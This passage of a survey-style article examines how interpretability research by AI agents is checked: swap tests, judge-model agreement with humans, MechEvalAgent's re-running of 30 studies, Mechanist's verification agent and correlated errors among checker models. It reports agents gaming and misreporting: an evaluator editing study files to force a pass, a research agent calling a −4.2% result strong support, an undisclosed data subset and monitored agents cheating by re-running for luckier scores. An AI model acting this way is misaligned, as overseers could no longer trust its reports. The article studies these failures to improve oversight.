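| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.12 | −0.08 / 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.32 |
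| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.08 | 0.38 |

A random grouping scores below zero because $b$ is based on whichever other group is nearest. The systems' averages near zero are therefore better than chance. The published groupings score far above the random ones on every task, which supports both the groupings and the test. Their scores are still well below the maximum of 1, so heads in the same group are only partly interchangeable.

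The test could help someone choose between several runs of the same agent, which often differ a lot. On the acronym task, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but its best one scored 0.30, higher than the published grouping. That circuit has only eight heads, so this is weak evidence that the agent improved on the researchers' grouping. On entity tracking, choosing the best run would not have helped much, since even that run scored far below the published grouping.

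Pythia is the only case where agreement with the published groups was almost unrelated to the swap score. The published answer may be partly wrong, as the doubts about head 2.6 suggest, and its grouping may also be a poor fit for this test. Four of its seven groups contain a single head, and a head alone in its group normally gets a silhouette score of 0, whatever it does. Two of these single heads reduce the model's confidence in words that appeared earlier. The published answer separates them because one lowers confidence in the wrong name and the other lowers confidence in the right one, but a swap test might well score them as similar.

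The distance between two heads can also be small because neither has much effect on the output, so swapping them changes little even if they do quite different things. A circuit with backup heads could easily contain such pairs. Two heads that do the same thing might also fail the test, because they are in layers far apart and take input in different forms.

The test also doesn't measure whether descriptions are correct. An agent could group the name movers correctly but wrongly claim that they copy the name of whoever spoke last, and the swap score would stay the same. This problem occurs in practice with entity tracking, where the published groups score well even though many of the heads called value fetchers don't match their description. Haklay and colleagues present the swap test as a proof of concept that does not solve all the problems with replication.

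Researchers can test a description without a published answer if it yields predictions. When Anthropic tested whether tools for reading activations helped an agent predict the effect of changing a prompt, it checked the predictions against the target model's actual behaviour.

### How far to trust a judge model

Most scores for written explanations depend on a language model's judgement. The best evidence that such judgements are sound comes from Khan and colleagues, who compared their judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two computer science graduate students who graded using the same instructions.

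Agreement between graders is easy to overstate, because two people who guess will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two graders each mark half of 40 answers as right and agree on 36, $p_o$ is 0.9, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. For component descriptions, which can score 0, 1 or 2, Khan and colleagues used a version of kappa that treats a disagreement between neighbouring scores as less serious than one between 0 and 2.

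| What the graders scored | Number | Human with human | Human with judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of components | 68 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Descriptions of tasks | 40 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Plans for causal tests | 68 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

On a larger set of outputs from only two backbones, the judge models' agreement with people was 0.75 for components and 0.86 for tasks. The judges are therefore nearly as reliable as a second person for component descriptions, and somewhat less reliable for task descriptions. They are not a good substitute for a person when grading experiment plans, although people don't agree much about those either. Agreement on the plans between one person and one model ranged from 0.23 to 0.59, and Khan and colleagues decided not to use the plan score as an official measure of their benchmark.

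These figures compare the lower of two human scores with the lower of two judge scores, because a description counts as good only if both graders rate it as good. Khan and colleagues chose this rule because they consider crediting a false claim worse than undervaluing an incomplete one. In practice, the rule gave nearly the same scores as the stricter judge alone. For descriptions by HyVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score was 0.59 from GPT-5.4 and 0.68 from Gemini, and the combined score was 0.58.

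The rule also limits self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour text they wrote themselves. HyVE's results contain only slight signs of this. As a judge, GPT-5.4 was harder on component descriptions by its own model than Gemini was, with 0.48 compared with 0.58. On task descriptions, however, each judge was more generous to its own model than the other judge was:

| Judge | HyVE with GPT-5.4 | HyVE with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
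|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Both judges rank Gemini first, but the gap is 12 points with one and 23 with the other. Each difference between the judges is only four or five of the 84 tasks, so it could be due to chance. The choice of judge could still change which of two closely matched agents ranks higher.

Haklay and colleagues had GPT-5 judge explanations written by Claude, which avoids the most obvious form of self-preference. But they used only one judge and report no comparison with human graders. GPT-5 may well be reliable at this task, because choosing between a few published descriptions is easier than grading an explanation from scratch. HyVE's results can't establish that, though, because they come from a different task.

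Scores for explanations of sparse-autoencoder features have a related problem, even when nobody suspects the judge of favouring anyone. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, varied four aspects of the method on two language models and found that the scores don't simply measure the features, though papers often compare them as if they did. According to the paper's title, choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variation in scores. If one paper reports a score of 0.7 and another reports 0.6, the difference may therefore come more from the scoring methods than from the explanations.

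Even a consistent score may favour the wrong explanations. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that could test hypotheses about features and steer the model. The agent only matched the scores of Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot labelling software. Human experts with access to all of Neuronpedia's tools scored worse than both. The experts may have written worse explanations, or the scoring may favour the kind of explanation that language models write. The ranking alone doesn't show which is true, so somebody has to check the explanations against the features.

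## Re-running the agent's work

A judge model that reads an agent's explanation can't verify that the agent ran the experiments it describes. A person who reads the full report can't either, because it contains only the numbers the agent selected. The code behind them may have used only part of the data, computed a different quantity or crashed before the last step. Readers can find such problems only by opening the files. For this reason, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out whole research projects, focuses on whether anyone can check their results.

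*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an agent that does this checking for interpretability research by examining and re-running the work behind a report.

### What MechEvalAgent checks

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code. It receives a study's plan, final report, code and data, along with a written walkthrough of the code. If an agent did the study, MechEvalAgent also gets the instructions that a person gave that agent. It then answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions in three parts:

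1. **Coherence.** MechEvalAgent compares the report's conclusions with the results recorded in the notebook, and the plan with the code. This can expose an agent that quietly replaced its planned method with one that gave better results. It also checks whether the effects are large enough to matter, whether the report justifies its main choices, and whether it gives error bars or a statistical test.
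2. **Reproducibility.** MechEvalAgent runs the code and looks for errors in its logic. A fresh session of the same model then repeats the study from the plan and code. It can't see the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which must agree to within 5%.
3. **Generalisation.** MechEvalAgent tests whether the finding correctly predicts what happens in a new model and on new data. If the study proposes a method, it also tries the method on a similar task.

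The generalisation test is lenient because one successful example is enough to pass and the agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. Sometimes the agent only checked that a new model's early layers do roughly the same job, which the human experts considered too weak.

Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times, and a study passed an item only if it did so in all three runs. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. They added file restrictions and version control to guard against such edits, but the agent still sometimes alters code that it should run unchanged. It also tends to use ambiguities in the checklist to avoid giving a negative verdict.

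### Thirty studies

The test set contained 30 studies. In ten, an agent investigated a claim from published research, such as one about the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. In another ten, an agent worked on an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were published projects by human researchers.

More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These figures make the research look worse than it was, because one failed item in one run was enough to count a study as failing. The items include redundant code, and the research agent fixed many of the programming errors in its next step. The rates for individual coherence items are more informative. The 3% in the table is calculated from the published average of 27.3% for the five items.

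| Coherence item | Studies that failed |
|---|---|
| The report gives error bars or a statistical test | 80% |
| The code follows the plan | 23% |
| The report justifies its main choices | 23% |
| The effect is large enough to matter | 7% |
| The conclusions match the recorded results | 3% |

None of the 20 studies by agents gave adequate error bars or statistical tests, while six of the ten by people did. Across all items, the human projects did only slightly better, passing 78.9% compared with about 75% for the agents' studies. One human project, on erasing concepts from a language model, reported probing experiments and tests against attacks, but its public code contained neither.

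### Two misleading results

The one study whose conclusions contradicted its recorded results was apparently the one on Mary and John. The agent had identified a circuit and measured how much of the full model's preference for the right name the circuit retained:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{average preference for the right name, circuit}}{\text{average preference for the right name, full model}}$$

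A circuit that accounts for the whole preference scores 100%, and one that favours neither name scores 0%. The agent's circuit scored −4.2%, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent nevertheless wrote in its report that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published circuit and reported what it expected to find. MechEvalAgent quoted the −4.2% as evidence against the conclusion, while the human expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

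Comparing the report with the notebook was enough to catch that mistake, but MechEvalAgent found the other case only by repeating the experiment. An agent studying how GPT-2 small predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's scores and the full model's. The replication found largely the same circuit but a correlation of 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention, while the replication used the full dataset. All three evaluation runs found the discrepancy, but the human expert found no problem.

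The difference between 0.66 and 0.72 is not in itself alarming. If each example contributes one pair of values, a correlation of 0.66 based on 20 examples has a standard error of about 0.13, so chance could easily explain the difference, and the replication's result was the better one. But readers of the report couldn't tell that the figure was so uncertain, and the same shortcut could hide a circuit that works on the first 20 examples and fails on the rest.

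An experiment can replicate even if it doesn't test the claim. For instance, HyVE's weak test of the head that computes a running fraction would probably give the same result every time.

### Agreement with human experts

Three human experts, who also co-wrote the paper, used the same checklist and re-ran the studies, with one expert per study. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 86.4% of items for the replications and on 80.5% for each of the other two groups.

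MechEvalAgent passed about three quarters of all items. If the experts passed about the same share, the two would agree on $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of items by chance, so their average agreement of 82.5% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5. Much of the disagreement was about redundant code, on which they agreed in only 30 to 40% of studies.

Agreement fell to about 45% when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Both restricted versions marked far too many items as failed. This supports running the code, though the drop is partly due to the checklist, which covers whether the code works. An evaluator that can't run the code has to guess at that.

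The experts found 87 problems, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of these. It also reported 51 that the experts had missed, mostly involving reproducibility. That count is uncertain because averages in the paper's appendix imply about 137. Some of the additional problems are clearly real, such as the undisclosed 20 examples. In another study, an agent claimed to have found a circuit for unanswerable questions, but switching it off had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components.

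MechEvalAgent also corrected one expert, who had criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason. The code showed that the agent switched only after a model failed to load. The experts took 2.2 hours per evaluation on average, while MechEvalAgent took less than half an hour for an agent's study and about an hour for a human project.

### A research system that checks itself

MechEvalAgent examines finished studies, whereas *Mechanist*, published in August 2026, includes checks in the research process. *Mechanist*'s verification agent first checks the data, the metrics and whether the reported results come from completed experiments. If the results support the hypothesis, the agent repeats the test with other methods, datasets or models.

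Work that passes both steps is finished. Anything else goes to an iteration agent, which also gets a separate review from GPT-5.4. The iteration agent sends a poor hypothesis back to the agent that proposed it and a poor experiment back to the agent that ran it. The cycle ends when the conclusions hold up or the budget runs out, so a project can end with a claim that never passed both steps.

One project investigated how models distinguish facts from other people's beliefs. A prompt might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then ask where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on such questions from 0.86 to 0.34. *Mechanist* counts a set of heads as the location of an ability only if switching them off lowers accuracy by at least 0.30, and by clearly more than switching off randomly chosen heads does.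 Accuracy on the other kinds of question may fall by no more than 0.10.

When *Mechanist* repeated the experiment on other models, it found a single attention head for other people's beliefs in two OLMo models and three Qwen2.5 models, but no clear one in the smaller Pythia-410M. The ability to keep to the facts despite someone's false belief usually depended on several heads, and in two of the larger models *Mechanist* had to select 25, so a study of Pythia-1B alone could have made the mechanism look much simpler.

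To measure reliability, *Mechanist* tests its system on 16 recent interpretability papers. The system received only the claim from each paper and had to design and run its own experiments without the paper or its code. Three human experts graded the work and gave the system 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores measure the quality of the work, not the share of claims the system confirmed. Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower. Two judge models also ranked *Mechanist*'s system first, but by a smaller margin.

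It is unclear how much the verification agent contributed to this lead, because the published ablation removes the database used to generate hypotheses, not the verification agent. The paper's examples suggest that a library of 32 interpretability methods helped. In one steering experiment, *Mechanist* used the method the task required, while Claude Code substituted another.

The paper doesn't report that any other research group has confirmed its discoveries. It is also inconsistent about which model it used in one experiment, where a teacher model passed on unsafe laboratory habits to a student model through answers that had passed a safety filter. The teacher is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. The difference matters because the teacher and student in such experiments normally start from the same model. A reader would have to check the code to find out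 which model was used.

Even a complete set of final files may not show that an agent ran an experiment many times and kept the best result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), mostly by re-running the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

### When checker and researcher share a backbone

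In that study, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed suspicious runs. All four of *Mechanist*'s agents used Claude Opus 4.7, and MechEvalAgent ran its replications in a fresh session of the same model.

Using the same model as researcher and checker is less of a problem when software can compute the answer than when the check requires judgment. Recomputing a correlation on the full dataset gives the same answer whichever model starts the program. But a model has to judge whether an ablation is a fair test of a claim, and if the researcher accepted a weak test, another copy of the same model may well accept it too.

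Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how well models check answers to problems with known solutions. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics and logic puzzles, and calculated how much a checker improves on the original answers:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

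Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the model instead checks its own work and accepts the same 54 correct answers but 32 wrong ones, 63% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 3 points.

Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Shared errors explain only part of this. Some models had already checked their work while solving the problem, which left fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers.

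This suggests using a checker from another company, but other evidence makes that look less helpful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested this by having current models pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one of them is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

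The paper converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

With $n = 3$ judges and an average correlation $\bar{\rho}$ of 0.56, the result is only 1.4. Among the six leading models tested, models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did (0.42 and 0.40). Some of these shared errors may come from wrong reference answers, which would make accurate judges appear to make the same mistakes.

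Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07), but a weak checker can be independent simply because it makes many mistakes of its own. A majority vote of the six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

These studies concern short questions, so they are only indirect evidence about checking research. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) provides more direct evidence because its agents audit claims from automated research against records of the work. In one example, a report left out a warning that the researcher had used the same validation set to choose a model and to evaluate it, which tends to make the final score too high. All three auditors missed the omission, so their agreement would have given false reassurance.

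Repeating a finding with a different method or dataset, as *Mechanist* does, may therefore protect against shared errors better than changing the model the checker runs on. Methods with different weaknesses are less likely to produce the same mistake.

### What human reviewers add

The human experts in the MechEvalAgent study found 20 problems that the agent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, for example, an agent reported that a neuron had an effect of +0.13 across the whole task. An expert noticed that the figure was real but came from translation alone.

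People can also judge whether a project answered its question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and they completed all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Re-running the code would probably have reproduced the same results.

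AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the project and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research design. The AI reviewers were right to reject these papers, though a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the human reviewers may have been biased too, since they had their own answers to the same questions and knew that agents had written the papers.

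Human time is limited, so Bai and colleagues suggest that people look most closely at items on which MechEvalAgent's repeated runs disagree. This would find many borderline cases but miss any mistake that every run makes, so reviewers would also have to examine some of the studies that passed every time.
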